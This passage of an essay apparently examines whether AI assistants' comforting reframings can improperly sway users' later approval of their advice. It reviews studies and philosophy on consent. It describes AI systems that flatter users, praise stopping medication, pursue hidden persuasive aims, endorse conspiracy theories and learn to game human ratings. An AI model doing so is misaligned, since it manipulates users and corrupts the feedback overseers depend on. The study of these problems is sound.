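| Flatters the user excessively | 17 of 34 |

Participants noticed when a reply broke an obvious rule or was plainly selling something, but they missed problems in replies that resembled a chatbot's usual politeness. In one scenario, the user had stopped taking their medication and felt spiritually awakened, and the assistant said it was proud of them. Several participants saw nothing wrong with this reply, and one called it "heart-warming". Participants who rated their own understanding of AI highly were not consistently better at noticing the problems.

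These figures probably overstate how well people notice manipulation in their own conversations. The participants were reading about someone else's conversation, with a neutral reply beside it for comparison, and a researcher had just asked them about manipulation. Mara sees only one reply and has a reason to like it. Reply A also looks more like flattery than like an advertisement.

A larger experiment, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when people are told about manipulation. In it, 488 American adults asked a chatbot for advice on a topic of their choice, such as managing money. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to push a harmful aim, such as risky investments, without revealing it. Half the participants saw no warnings or explanations. The rest saw a warning after the chatbot's third reply and could then click on any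 reply to see which phrase was manipulative, how it might be influencing them and what hidden aim it served. Everyone rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

Without the warnings, people moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. With them, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Those who got the warnings also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30 on a seven-point scale) and were less convinced that the chatbot meant well. People's confidence in their own beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups, even though the chatbot had moved one group much further than the other.

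Even people who had seen the warnings rarely confronted the chatbot about its motives. Smith and colleagues sorted the 1,927 messages these people sent and found that they went along with the conversation in 40.5%, disputed what the chatbot had said in 28.4%, and questioned its intentions in only 4.6%, with remarks such as "are you trying to manipulate me". People seem more inclined to dispute a claim than to ask why someone is making it, and reply A contains no claim worth disputing.

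The warnings were also better than any a real product could offer today, because they relied on the chatbot's own report of which tactic it was using. When two of the researchers tried to label 100 replies by reading them, they agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs at all. An outside auditor reading Mara's chat would face the same problem, and a single kind sentence would give the auditor even less evidence.

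The experiment also suggests a problem for the disclosure test. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest explanation reduced the effect of reply A by the same 78%. The reply would then raise Mara's judgement by about 0.5 points instead of 2.2, to −1.3 rather than +0.4. Training based only on her rating would favour an assistant that gives no explanation, so developers who want openness would have to require it separately.

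### What the law covers

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

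Recital 29, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, describes techniques that people aren't aware of and others that they notice but can't control or resist, so the drafters sided with the philosophers who think manipulation can be open. It adds that the ban shouldn't affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, such as explicit consent. The ban therefore doesn't cover a therapist who uses an AI tool to help a consenting client reinterpret an accident. A general assistant that comforts a customer isn't treating anyone and can't rely on that exception, though the ban may not cover it anyway.

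In 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the ban. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the ban is interpreted. The Commission recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, for instance because they can game human feedback, so the ban can apply even if the developer didn't plan them. But the ban still requires significant harm. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking. The discomfort of quitting doesn't count as significant harm, so the chatbot falls outside the ban even though its method is hidden.

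Reply A would very probably be legal too. A kinder rating harms Mara little, if at all. If the reply led her to miss the deadline for a complaint, she could lose up to 3,000 euros, and a court would have to decide whether that loss was significant and whether one true sentence had seriously impaired her decision.

Illinois has gone further on therapy with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025. The act bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and some supporting tasks, but may not let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Clients must agree in writing before therapists use AI to support sessions that they record or transcribe. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, a sensible rule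 that would also be useful outside therapy. But the act applies to services meant to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, and an assistant that recommends a course and later reassures the user about it probably isn't offering such a service.

### Agreeing to feel better

Suppose Mara meets every formal requirement for consent. She writes, "I keep lying awake over this. Help me feel better about it." The assistant explains that it will suggest another way of seeing things, and she agrees. It sends reply A, she sleeps, and a month later she gives the advice a good rating.

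Mara agreed to a change in how she felt about losing the money, but not in what she thought of the advice, and she may not have noticed that the two were connected. In the sum that represented her judgement, the weight on money determines both how much the loss hurts and how badly the advice scores, so the assistant can't reduce the hurt without also improving the advice's score.

Other reframings don't have this side effect. The assistant could tell Mara, "You made a reasonable decision on the advice you had, and the advice was poor." If she is lying awake because she feels stupid, this may comfort her more than reply A, and it would lower her rating. An assistant that always comforts her in ways that also clear it of blame is doing something she didn't ask for.

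The problem is milder in ordinary therapy, because the therapist usually didn't cause the trouble that brought the client in. When a client is angry with the therapist, a good therapist takes the complaint seriously and may suggest talking to someone else about it. A surgeon whose operation went wrong may comfort the patient, but few hospitals would let him advise her on whether to sue.

Mara could still agree to the larger change. She might say that she is tired of blaming the assistant and wants to let that go as well, and refusing would be patronising. But the assistant would have to ask her about this separately and tell her that a rating is coming. It would be simpler to collect her rating of the advice before offering any comfort. Once she had given her −1.8, the assistant could say whatever helped her sleep.

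## Endorsement on reflection: whose later approval counts

Collecting Mara's rating before comforting her would record what she thought before anyone changed her mind. But people often trust their later opinion more than their first one. Imagine a man who sees a therapist about a quarrel with his brother and is annoyed when she asks about his own part in it. He nearly stops going. A year later the brothers are on speaking terms, and he thanks her for continuing to ask. If asked which of his two opinions of her should count, he would probably choose the second.

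A developer could make the same appeal. If Mara says in six months that she is glad the assistant helped her see the course differently, it seems presumptuous for anyone else to object.

Subsequent consent is approval a person gives only after someone has influenced or interfered with them. Endorsement on reflection is a stricter standard. It requires that the person would approve after thinking it over and knowing how the other party influenced them. The man with the brother meets this standard because he remembers the question and how much he disliked it, but Mara might approve without knowing that anything happened.

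### Consent after the fact

Philosophers developed the idea of subsequent consent mainly for paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later see the point of them. Rosemary Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) built a general theory on consent. She counts an act as paternalistic if it coercively interferes with someone mainly to protect or promote their welfare, and she justifies it by that person's actual consent, given before or after the interference. People who never express consent can also count as consenting if they would consent when asked.

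The theory fits an example from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him, so a passer-by grabs him. When he learns about the bridge, he won't mind having been grabbed. If that justifies grabbing him, nobody has to claim to know better than he does what is good for him.

Critics found the idea of subsequent consent incoherent. Donald VanDeVeer argued that people keep a right until they give it up, so consent on Friday can't remove a right that someone violated on Monday. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, answers by separating consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. You can be glad about how things turned out and still want him to pay for your ruined belongings. For Chwang, consent means not minding, in the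 practical sense that you give up any claim to compensation, and you can do that afterwards. He consented in this way himself when a graduate student cited one of his drafts and only then asked permission.

The distinction matters for Mara, who may be glad she took the course, because it settled her doubts about her career, and still think somebody owes her something for the bad advice. A rating of 4 out of 5 could mean that she is pleased with how things turned out, that she forgives the bad advice, or that she doesn't mind how the assistant persuaded her.

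Chwang's definition also makes her consent easy to obtain. Reply A, the remark that she now knows what to avoid, works by getting her to mind the loss less. If it also led her to drop her complaint, that one sentence would have produced both the change and the attitude that is supposed to excuse the change.

### When the influence produces the approval

Chwang discusses an extreme version of this problem, in which a mad scientist brainwashes bystanders into consenting to whatever he has done to them. A cult that raises children to accept its restrictions does something similar more slowly. So do ordinary parents, who restrict their children and also teach them the values by which the children later approve of the restrictions.

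Chwang thinks that when people have changed their minds, the question is which of their opinions counts for more. The same question comes up with prior consent, since someone may refuse an operation while sober and agree to it while drunk. Joel Feinberg would go by the opinion the person formed most voluntarily or, if the two were equally voluntary, perhaps by the earlier one.

This standard doesn't clearly favour either of Mara's judgments. In the first week nobody had influenced her, but she was upset and short of sleep. A month later she is calm, partly because of the assistant. Reframing often calms people down, so a rule that favours the calmer opinion will tend to favour the one the reframing produced. Chwang doubts that any simple rule works. He imagines a creature that is confused for its whole life except for five lucid minutes. While confused, it likes its red hat. While lucid,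 it decides the hat is demeaning and forbids anyone to let it wear the hat again. Chwang doesn't know whether anyone should obey.

Children raised in a cult never had an earlier opinion to compare with their later one, so in their case Chwang looks at what caused the consent. Brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning. The passer-by at the bridge doesn't interfere with the man's reasoning, so the man still makes up his own mind about having been grabbed. Prior consent has the same weakness, because an agreement that someone brainwashed you into signing beforehand is worthless. Chwang concludes that the problem is how consent is caused, not when it is given, and leaves it to others to work out which causes are acceptable.

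That is a good defence of subsequent consent in principle, but Mara's case depends almost entirely on the part he leaves open. She read a true sentence in Reply A, thought about it and agreed, so the reply didn't bypass her reasoning as a drug would. If something went wrong, it was that training had selected the sentence for its effect on her rating, which she didn't know and so couldn't take into account.

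Chwang is also too quick to dismiss Peter Gardner's objection that nostalgia makes people approve of past hardships too easily. Chwang replies that wishful thinking likewise makes people consent too easily in advance, and that there is no reason to think nostalgia is more common. If an assistant earned higher scores by encouraging nostalgia, that would be a reason to think so.

### Rawls's two converts

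Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, gives an example in which later approval is sincere but doesn't justify what was done. Two people of sound mind hold different religious or philosophical beliefs, and someone forces both, against their wishes, through a psychological process that converts each to the other's view. In time, both sincerely accept their new beliefs. Rawls says it was still wrong to put them through this, even if nobody could rationally criticise what they now believe.

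Suppose a process swaps the beliefs of a Catholic and an atheist, and both approve afterward. If the process is repeated, they return to their old beliefs and approve again. If later approval were enough to justify a conversion, it would justify both the first conversions and the ones that undid them. They would approve whichever way the process changed them, so their approval can't be evidence that either change was an improvement.

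Rawls gives later approval a role in justifying paternalism, but he doesn't think it is enough. He asks what rules about paternalism people would accept if they chose the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it. They would want protection for times when they can't decide for themselves, for instance as children or after a serious injury. Anyone who acts for them must be able to argue that they will agree with the decision once they develop or recover their powers of reason. The person's reason or will must also have evidently failed or be absent, and the intervention must follow the principles of justice and the person's more permanent aims. If nobody knows those aims, it must follow the things that people want whatever else they want. Without such limits, he says, the rules would allow "assaults on one's convictions and character" by anyone who could get consent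 later.

Mara's reason hasn't failed; she is annoyed about losing 3,000 euros. On Rawls's account, nobody may override her view of the course for her own good. But the people in his conversion example had refused to be converted, while Mara brought her troubles to the assistant and was never asked whether she wanted her view changed. One sentence in a chat is also much weaker than a conversion process, though a month of selected sentences is more similar to one.

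The condition about permanent aims is useful even in mild cases. If Mara has always been careful with money and is saving for a flat, making the fee seem unimportant works against something she has wanted for years. If she has complained since university that she worries too much about money, reply A may help her live as she has long wanted to.

Later approval isn't always necessary either. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that if the man at the bridge condemned his rescuer, the rescue would still have been justified, as long as nobody knew at the time that he would object. Stopping him again, however, would be wrong. By the same reasoning, if Mara says she would rather the assistant left her regrets alone, her objection may not prove that the first attempt was wrong, but the assistant shouldn't try again.

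People can also change their minds more than once. Tziporah Kasachkoff asked what a defender of subsequent consent should say about someone who becomes grateful and later regrets it. Mara might approve in March and change her mind in October, when a friend who took the same course gets a refund.

### Approving of how the change came about

In a 1991 article on autonomy, the philosopher John Christman focused on how people came to want things rather than on what they now want. Roughly, a desire or value is a person's own if they wouldn't have resisted the way it developed had they paid attention to that process. Their lack of resistance doesn't count if they are deceiving themselves or if something that hampers self-reflection explains it.

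Rawls's converts could fail this test even though they sincerely hold their new faiths. If the process left their memories intact, either might still believe but object to having been made to believe. The man with the brother would pass. Mara can't pass or fail until somebody tells her what happened, because she can't accept or reject a history she doesn't know. Christman's repair therefore requires the same information as the disclosure test, but requires it afterwards, when the chat may no longer be available.

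A thorough influence can also change what people think of the influence. A cult may teach its members that they found the truth through sleepless nights and isolation, and they will look back on both with gratitude. Christman can answer that such people aren't reflecting properly. But a member who has learned to treat doubt as weakness may reflect every evening and always reach the same conclusion. To say that this reflection doesn't count, we need a standard of good reflection that doesn't come from the member's own approval, and subsequent consent was appealing because it seemed to need no such standard.

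The test can also reject too much. Suppose a woman learned punctuality from a teacher who bullied her. She hates how she learned it, but she values being on time, and it would be strange to tell her that the value isn't really hers. Mara might also resent how the assistant changed her mind and still decide, knowing everything, that the fee isn't worth another bad night. Her view of the course is separate from her view of how she came to it, so one answer can't cover both.

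### Steering the change oneself

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, judges whether a change in values is legitimate by how it came about, not by whether anyone approves of it. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that human values can change, that some of these changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems increasingly affect which ones happen. She avoids asking whether the new values are better, because a change in values also changes the standard for answering. She proposes that a change is legitimate to the extent that the person determines it and can slow, stop or redirect it as it happens.

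She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks until he comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. Finley watches the videos that a recommender system offers and within weeks is obsessed with jazz. Daniel's change looks legitimate and Elsa's doesn't. Finley's is hard to classify because nobody forced it, but the system may serve to raise its owner's revenue and may exploit compulsive habits.

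Mara's case is closest to Finley's. She opened the chat herself and could have closed it, but she had no reason to steer the conversation because she didn't know it was taking her anywhere. An assistant could help by showing her where the conversation is heading and offering a way to turn back. Unlike a test of later approval, this check can happen while her view is still changing.

Ammann also warns against preventing legitimate change. A society that kept people from pursuits that might change them would deprive them of an important freedom, and she thinks AI could do this without anyone planning it. A firm that sorts job applications by fixed criteria will miss good candidates who don't meet them, and may never learn that the criteria were too narrow. An assistant that suggests hobbies based on someone's current tastes may keep them from finding one they wouldn't have thought of.

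Giving a person's earlier self the final say can commit an assistant to preserving judgements that are bad for that person. Carroll and colleagues consider an objective that scores everything by the judgement a person held at the start. In their example, Charlie endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. A chatbot that keeps scoring itself by those preferences will encourage the patterns, even if Charlie was going to question them a few months later. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An assistant that kept to his original ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and then keep him in that life. An assistant that refused to offer Mara any new view of the course would also hold her to whatever she thought in her worst week.

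A critic replied to Ammann that some changes are acceptable even though nobody can stop them halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. The person might be glad of the change both now and later, when they know more. Ammann admitted that the argument was attractive, but she doubted that each person has one wiser future self whose verdict anybody could consult. She accepted that her criterion would sometimes rule out good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process let each person back out.

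That is a demanding requirement, and therapy often meets part of it through consent. A therapist can tell someone at the outset that a treatment is painful to interrupt and let them decide whether to begin. Ammann's criterion therefore works best alongside consent, which covers the periods when turning back is difficult.

### What users of one assistant approved of

The philosophers stipulate what the people in their examples come to approve of. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at what real users approved of, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Its two lead authors work at Anthropic, and the team is different from the one that scored reframings for rationality.

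They say an interaction disempowers someone to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less in line with those values. They use "values" to mean lasting principles, not passing preferences. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant distorts the person's beliefs if it leads them to think the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It distorts their value judgement if it unconsciously pressures them to put economic needs above the environment when that isn't what they care about most. It distorts their action if it drafts a public comment for them that doesn't express their position.

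Reply B, the false promise of a refund, plainly distorts a belief. Whether reply A distorts a value judgement depends on what money has meant to Mara over the years, and an assistant could not learn that from a single conversation.

Because transcripts seldom show people's values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. One Claude model screened the conversations, and a stronger one rated them on four levels, from none to severe. A conversation had severe potential for distorted beliefs if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusion or made up information. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient measure on a four-level scale.

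Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. Conversations about regret and past choices are presumably more like the first group.

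The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written for them. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). They found no distorted value judgements in that week's conversations.

To find out what users thought, they used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

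| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-up, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Higher |
| Signs of distorted value judgements | Much lower |
| Signs of distorted actions | Much lower |

People may fail to notice when an assistant distorts their beliefs, but the method doesn't support the conclusion that they notice when it distorts their values. Sharma and colleagues recognised distorted value judgements and actions largely by users' expressions of regret. They explain the low ratings of these conversations in the same way, since someone who has just written "I should have listened to my own intuition" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. A user whose values had shifted and who was content would have shown no sign of it. The researchers compare this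 to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later.

The finding about false beliefs is more informative because those cases were identified by signs that users had adopted the belief or acted on it. Some cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships over conspiracy theories that the assistant had endorsed, and most went on believing them. People withdraw approval when they recognise that something has gone wrong, and someone with a false belief usually hasn't recognised that.

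The comparison above gives only the direction of the effect on approval, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate how approval works as evidence. Suppose users approve of 80 in every 100 conversations that leave their beliefs sound and 85 in every 100 that leave them with a false one. A thumbs-up would then multiply the odds that the conversation misled the user by 85/80, or about 1.06, making it very weak evidence that the user was misled rather than evidence that their beliefs are sound.

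These ratings have other limits. Each covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and users of other assistants may differ from both. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow users over time. Most importantly for Mara, a thumbs-up is a quick reaction. A user who was delighted in June might have been appalled by September, and the study didn't measure how many were. It is strong evidence against relying on immediate approval, but only indirect evidence against relying on endorsement on reflection.

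Users' raw approval also doesn't pass directly into an assistant's training. The researchers had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. They then picked the replies that scored highest on a reward model Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. This didn't change the rate of disempowering replies much. So the model's scores didn't favor such replies, as users apparently do, but they didn't discourage them either.

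### Requiring every version of the person to agree

If neither the earlier nor the later self can be trusted alone, a designer might require both to agree. Carroll and colleagues formalise this, using their model of a person whose reward function can change, as a rule they call unambiguous desirability. Let π be a policy, meaning a way for the AI to choose its actions, and let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing. Write EU_θ(π) for the total score that π can expect when a person in cognitive state θ judges the whole course of events. The policy π is unambiguously desirable if

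EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach.

The rule requires every version of the person to like the influence at least as much as inaction. Suppose an AI could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so he has two reachable states, uninfluenced and influenced. Over three steps, uninfluenced Bob scores inaction at 30 and constant conspiracy videos at −300, while influenced Bob scores them at −300 and 300. Even showing one video fails, because uninfluenced Bob would score that plan at 10 + 10 − 100 = −80, less than the 30 he gives inaction. The only policy that passes is doing nothing, which always passes because the rule compares it with itself.

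The numbers are the same for Diana's trainer, so the rule that protects Bob also leaves Diana inactive. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is often this restrictive, and suggest that if it permits no action, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

The rule is strict because a single state is enough for a veto, and "reachable" covers every state that some policy could bring about. An AI that can change someone in more ways therefore needs approval from more possible versions of that person. If an assistant could make Mara so suspicious that she took all kindness for a trick, her objection in that hypothetical state could rule out being kind to her today. Real therapy would often fail too. A client in a deep depression may be convinced that treatment is worse than being left alone, and under this rule that conviction is enough to forbid treatment.

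It does allow influence that the possible selves agree on. Mara would want to hear about the complaint deadline whether she cared mostly about the money or mostly about what she learned, so reminding her would pass. Among policies that pass, Carroll and colleagues would choose one that can't be made better for any state without being made worse for another.

Oddly, the rule gives no reason to reject reply A if Mara's scores cover only money, skills and clarity. The course is worth −1.8 by her first weights and +0.4 by her later weights, whether or not the assistant sends the reply. The reply changes her weights but nothing that she is scoring, so by either set of weights it is exactly as good as silence. By her first weights, the reply is worse than silence only if it makes her miss the deadline.

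Carroll and colleagues' model lacks a score for the change itself. Reply A fails if the first Mara would resent being talked round, and passes if she would welcome it and her later self agrees. The rule also needs to define doing nothing, which the researchers admit is difficult. For example, when someone writes at midnight that she can't sleep, not answering will affect her too.

### Asking before and after

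The missing score has to come from Mara, so a developer could ask her for it once before the reframing and once after. How well this would work is an open question, but the cases above suggest what to ask.

When Mara first says that the course was a mistake, she could use a short form to rate the advice and say whether she would like help seeing things differently. A separate question would cover whether that help may extend to her opinion of the advice. The developer keeps her dated answers. If she says no, the assistant can still sympathise and give her facts, and she can change her answer at any time.

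Some weeks later, she would see her original rating of −1.8, so she wouldn't have to rely on memory. She would also see the replies that seem most likely to have changed her mind, a plain statement of what the developer knows about why the assistant gives replies like these, and any relevant facts that the assistant got wrong or left out, such as the refund terms. These facts matter most for false beliefs, because thinking harder won't expose a falsehood she has no reason to doubt.

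She would then answer separate questions about what she thinks of the advice now, whether she minds how her opinion changed, and whether the assistant may do the same again. The wording should be neutral, because a question like "Are you glad we helped you feel better?" pushes her toward saying yes.

Someone other than the assistant should ask whether the person still approves, because in a chat the assistant could reframe the question along with the course. At a minimum, the question should be on a fixed form that the assistant can't alter. An interviewer from outside the company would be better, because the company's own survey team has some of the same reasons to hope for a good answer.

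If Mara agreed beforehand and still approves once she knows everything, it is hard to object on her behalf. If she refused beforehand and the assistant went ahead, she is like Rawls's converts, and her later approval doesn't excuse what the assistant did. If nobody asked her beforehand, her informed approval afterwards counts for something, but she can only guess whether she would have agreed at the time, because her state of mind has since changed. If she agreed and now objects, the assistant should stop, but her objection doesn't prove manipulation, since even honest comfort can look calculated once someone has explained how it works.

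The second round of questions can also distress people. A user who rereads a rating from her worst week could start losing sleep again, and a widower shouldn't have to grade the conversations that helped him through the funeral. People need to be able to skip it, and a developer could ask a sample of users instead of everyone. An average from that sample could still hide the mistreatment of a minority, as in Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment. The developer should therefore read the objections one by one, starting with those from people who were in distress during the conversation.

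## Effects on wellbeing and later decisions

Someone can fully understand how a reframing worked, approve of it, and still be worse off for it. Mara might be glad she stopped worrying about the course and then lose another 3,000 euros in the same way. To find out whether a reframing helped her, a developer would need to know how she has felt since and what she chose next. Researchers have started to measure how people feel after an AI reframes something for them, but they know much less about what people choose afterwards.

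### What people gain when an AI does the reframing

The most thorough evidence comes from a randomised trial by Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, which tested a chatbot called *overit* on 254 adults in the United States and Britain who had been through a breakup. The researchers assigned 121 people to a single conversation of about 20 minutes and 133 to questionnaires alone. The chatbot looked for a "limiting belief", such as "I'll never find love again", and questioned it much as a cognitive therapist would.

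A model told to both comfort and challenge someone often only comforts them. Menzel and colleagues therefore ran the model twice at each turn. One call wrote the reply, and the other checked whether the conversation had reached certain milestones, including the chatbot challenging the belief.

Participants filled in a 16-item scale of breakup distress, on which lower scores are better.

| Average distress score | Talked to the chatbot | Questionnaires only |
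|---|---|---|
| At the start | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| After a week | 26.6 | 32.2 |
| After about 36 days | 26.0 | 29.0 |

Among people who answered both times, the chatbot group improved by 0.70 standard deviations more than the comparison group after a week, and by 0.26 more after 36 days. The gap narrowed because the comparison group kept improving. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up a recovery that was already under way. That would still be worthwhile, since it could spare people weeks of distress.

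The comparison group had no conversation, so a sympathetic chatbot that challenged nothing might have done as well. The chatbot group also saw a "breakup recovery score" based on their distress, and seeing it may have affected their later answers. A third of the participants dropped out by the end of the first week. The breakups had happened nearly 18 months earlier on average, and almost a third of participants were already in a new relationship.

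The trial measured distress by self-report, and nobody checked whether the new beliefs were true. One participant concluded that they had done their best and that someone they trusted had failed them. Another concluded that they had been sabotaging themselves. Both may be right, but their former partners might have described events differently. The researchers also did not measure later choices. At the start, 42% of participants were still in contact with their former partner, and the researchers could have asked in a follow-up what they did about it.

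GPT-4 has also outperformed people at writing reframings. Li, Herderich and colleagues compared it with humans trained in reframing, in experiments with 3,740 participants altogether (*Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*). Outside raters found GPT-4's reframings of invented situations more effective. When people described a bad situation of their own to either a human or GPT-4 and rated the reframing they received, GPT-4's again scored higher. Paying the human writers for better work made them spend longer on it but didn't close the gap, which the researchers attributed to skill rather than effort. Telling raters that a reframing came from an AI lowered its score, though GPT-4 stayed ahead.

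This study compared AI help with human help rather than with no help, and it measured how effective the reappraisal seemed. The situations were invented and only a few sentences long, so raters had no other facts to check a comforting reply against. The ratings also don't show whether a person who finds a reply effective at the time will act more sensibly a month later.

*User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 100 employees of a large American technology company talked through a stressful work situation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot led them through the steps of reappraisal and let them come up with the new interpretation themselves. Employees spent 23 minutes on average. The intensity of their stress fell by 0.29 points on a five-point scale, and they came to see stress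 itself more positively. Their sense of the situation's demands and of their resources for meeting them improved slightly, but by amounts that chance could explain.

This study compared people before and after one session, with no second group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the chatbot and how much from spending 23 minutes writing about a problem. The employees' messages also became less negative towards the end, as scored by mood-analysis software. This adds to the questionnaire results but measures only tone. An employee with an impossible deadline might feel calmer and still not ask for an extension.

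The smallest study, *Reframing Life Experiences*, had four participants. It describes a system that turns older people's conversations about their photographs into short films with a third-person narrator and cinematic effects. Looking at the still photographs tended to prolong anger and sadness, whereas after the films three of the four participants named joy as their main emotion. That is enough to justify a larger study. The comparison covered emotions but not what people remembered afterwards. This omission matters more than it would for a text chat, because a generated film shows scenes that no camera recorded, and imagining events can lead people to remember things that never happened.

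### When feeling better has a cost

Psychologists long treated reappraisal as the best way to manage bad feelings. Ford and Troy (2019), in *Reappraisal Reconsidered*, reviewed its costs, several of which concern situations a person could change.

Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013), in *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation*, predicted that reappraisal would help people under stress they can't control, where they can change only themselves, and harm them under stress they can control. They measured 170 people's skill at reappraisal, how severe and how controllable their recent troubles had been, and how depressed they were. People who were better at reappraisal were less depressed when their troubles were uncontrollable but more depressed when their troubles were controllable.

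One explanation is that someone skilled at reappraisal comes to feel better about a bad landlord and stays, while someone less skilled stays frustrated and moves out. But the finding is a correlation from a single sample, and the journal later published a corrigendum to the paper. People who are already depressed may also leave solvable problems unsolved for other reasons. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Keeping Emotions in Check May Not Always Benefit Psychological Health*, Troy suggested that when a situation is controllable, solving the problem or seeking support from others may work better than reappraisal.

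People can control some parts of most events but not others. Mara can't undo paying the fee, but she can complain until the end of the month and choose her next adviser differently. A therapist who followed Troy's finding would help her accept the payment and stay focused on the complaint and the choice of adviser. Reply A, "you now know what to avoid", eases her distress about all three.

Politics offers a larger test, because individual voters can do little about an election result but can do something about what follows. *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Ford, Feinberg and colleagues, 2018) covers six samples totalling 1,552 Hillary Clinton voters. In the first, Berkeley students who had done more to see the result in a less negative light reported less protesting, donating and volunteering in the weeks after the election. In a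 second sample, online workers who had reappraised more intended to do less. Two months later, the link with what they had actually done was weaker, and it was not significant in the main analysis.

The next two samples watched a three-minute film of news about Donald Trump. People who succeeded in reappraising it felt less anger, worry and sadness, and they planned less political action for the rest of the year. In the last two samples, Ford and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to reappraise a similar film, with suggestions such as "When we look back on this in 20 years, it will be a blip," and the other half to let their feelings come. According to the researchers, these experiments again support the idea that reappraisal weakens negative emotion, which in turn weakens people's intentions to act.

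Even in the experiments, the link between negative emotion and action is only a correlation. Random assignment can show that reappraising reduces negative emotion, but nobody randomly assigned the emotion itself, so its link to action could reflect something else, such as how much a person cares about politics. Emotion also explained only a modest share of the link between successful reappraisal and planned action when people reappraised without instructions. In the two film samples of this kind, the overall link was −0.28 and −0.22 in standardised units, and the part that ran through negative emotion was −0.06 and −0.03. Perhaps people who can see the news as less bad also believe there is less to protest about, however they feel.

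A similar pattern appeared during the coronavirus pandemic, when it was clearer what people ought to do. Smith, Willroth and colleagues (2021), in *Coping With Health Threats*, followed 1,241 Americans for three months from February 2020. People who successfully reappraised the outbreak felt less afraid. Lower fear was associated with better mental health, but also with less of the protective behaviour that health authorities recommended, such as wearing masks and keeping their distance. But when people used reappraisal to feel more grateful to others or inspired by them, their mental health was better and they protected themselves as much as before.

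That exception is useful to anyone writing a comforting reply, because it distinguishes downplaying a threat from mentioning something good alongside it. "It's only money" downplays Mara's loss. "Your friend who checked the car would probably look over the next course with you" reminds her that she has help without downplaying the loss. The study was observational, since the researchers could hardly encourage people to take fewer precautions, so it doesn't prove that the second kind of reply is safe.

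Acting less on feelings isn't always bad. In *Emotion Regulation and Attitudes Toward Conflict in Colombia*, researchers trained people in reappraisal and then showed them a presentation about violence by the FARC guerrillas. The training reduced their negative emotions and made them more supportive of conciliatory statements. Many people would call that an improvement, though a victim's family might not. So a test of reframing has to measure whether people choose well afterwards, not just how much they do.

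### Why relief can remove a reason to act

Fear, anger and regret are unpleasant but informative. Fear of an illness gets people to take a screening test. People feel regret when they compare what happened with what would have happened if they had chosen differently, so it draws their attention to the choice. Mara lies awake thinking that she should have spoken to someone who did the job. If a reframing removes her regret and nothing replaces it, she may feel better but have no particular reason to make that phone call next time.

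Suppose the assistant now recommends a second course, also for 3,000 euros. Mara can sign up at once or first spend an afternoon talking to someone in the trade. If 30% of such recommendations would suit her badly and the conversation would expose half of the bad ones, checking saves her 0.3 × 0.5 × 3,000 = 450 euros on average. If she values her afternoon at 200 euros, checking leaves her 250 euros better off on average.

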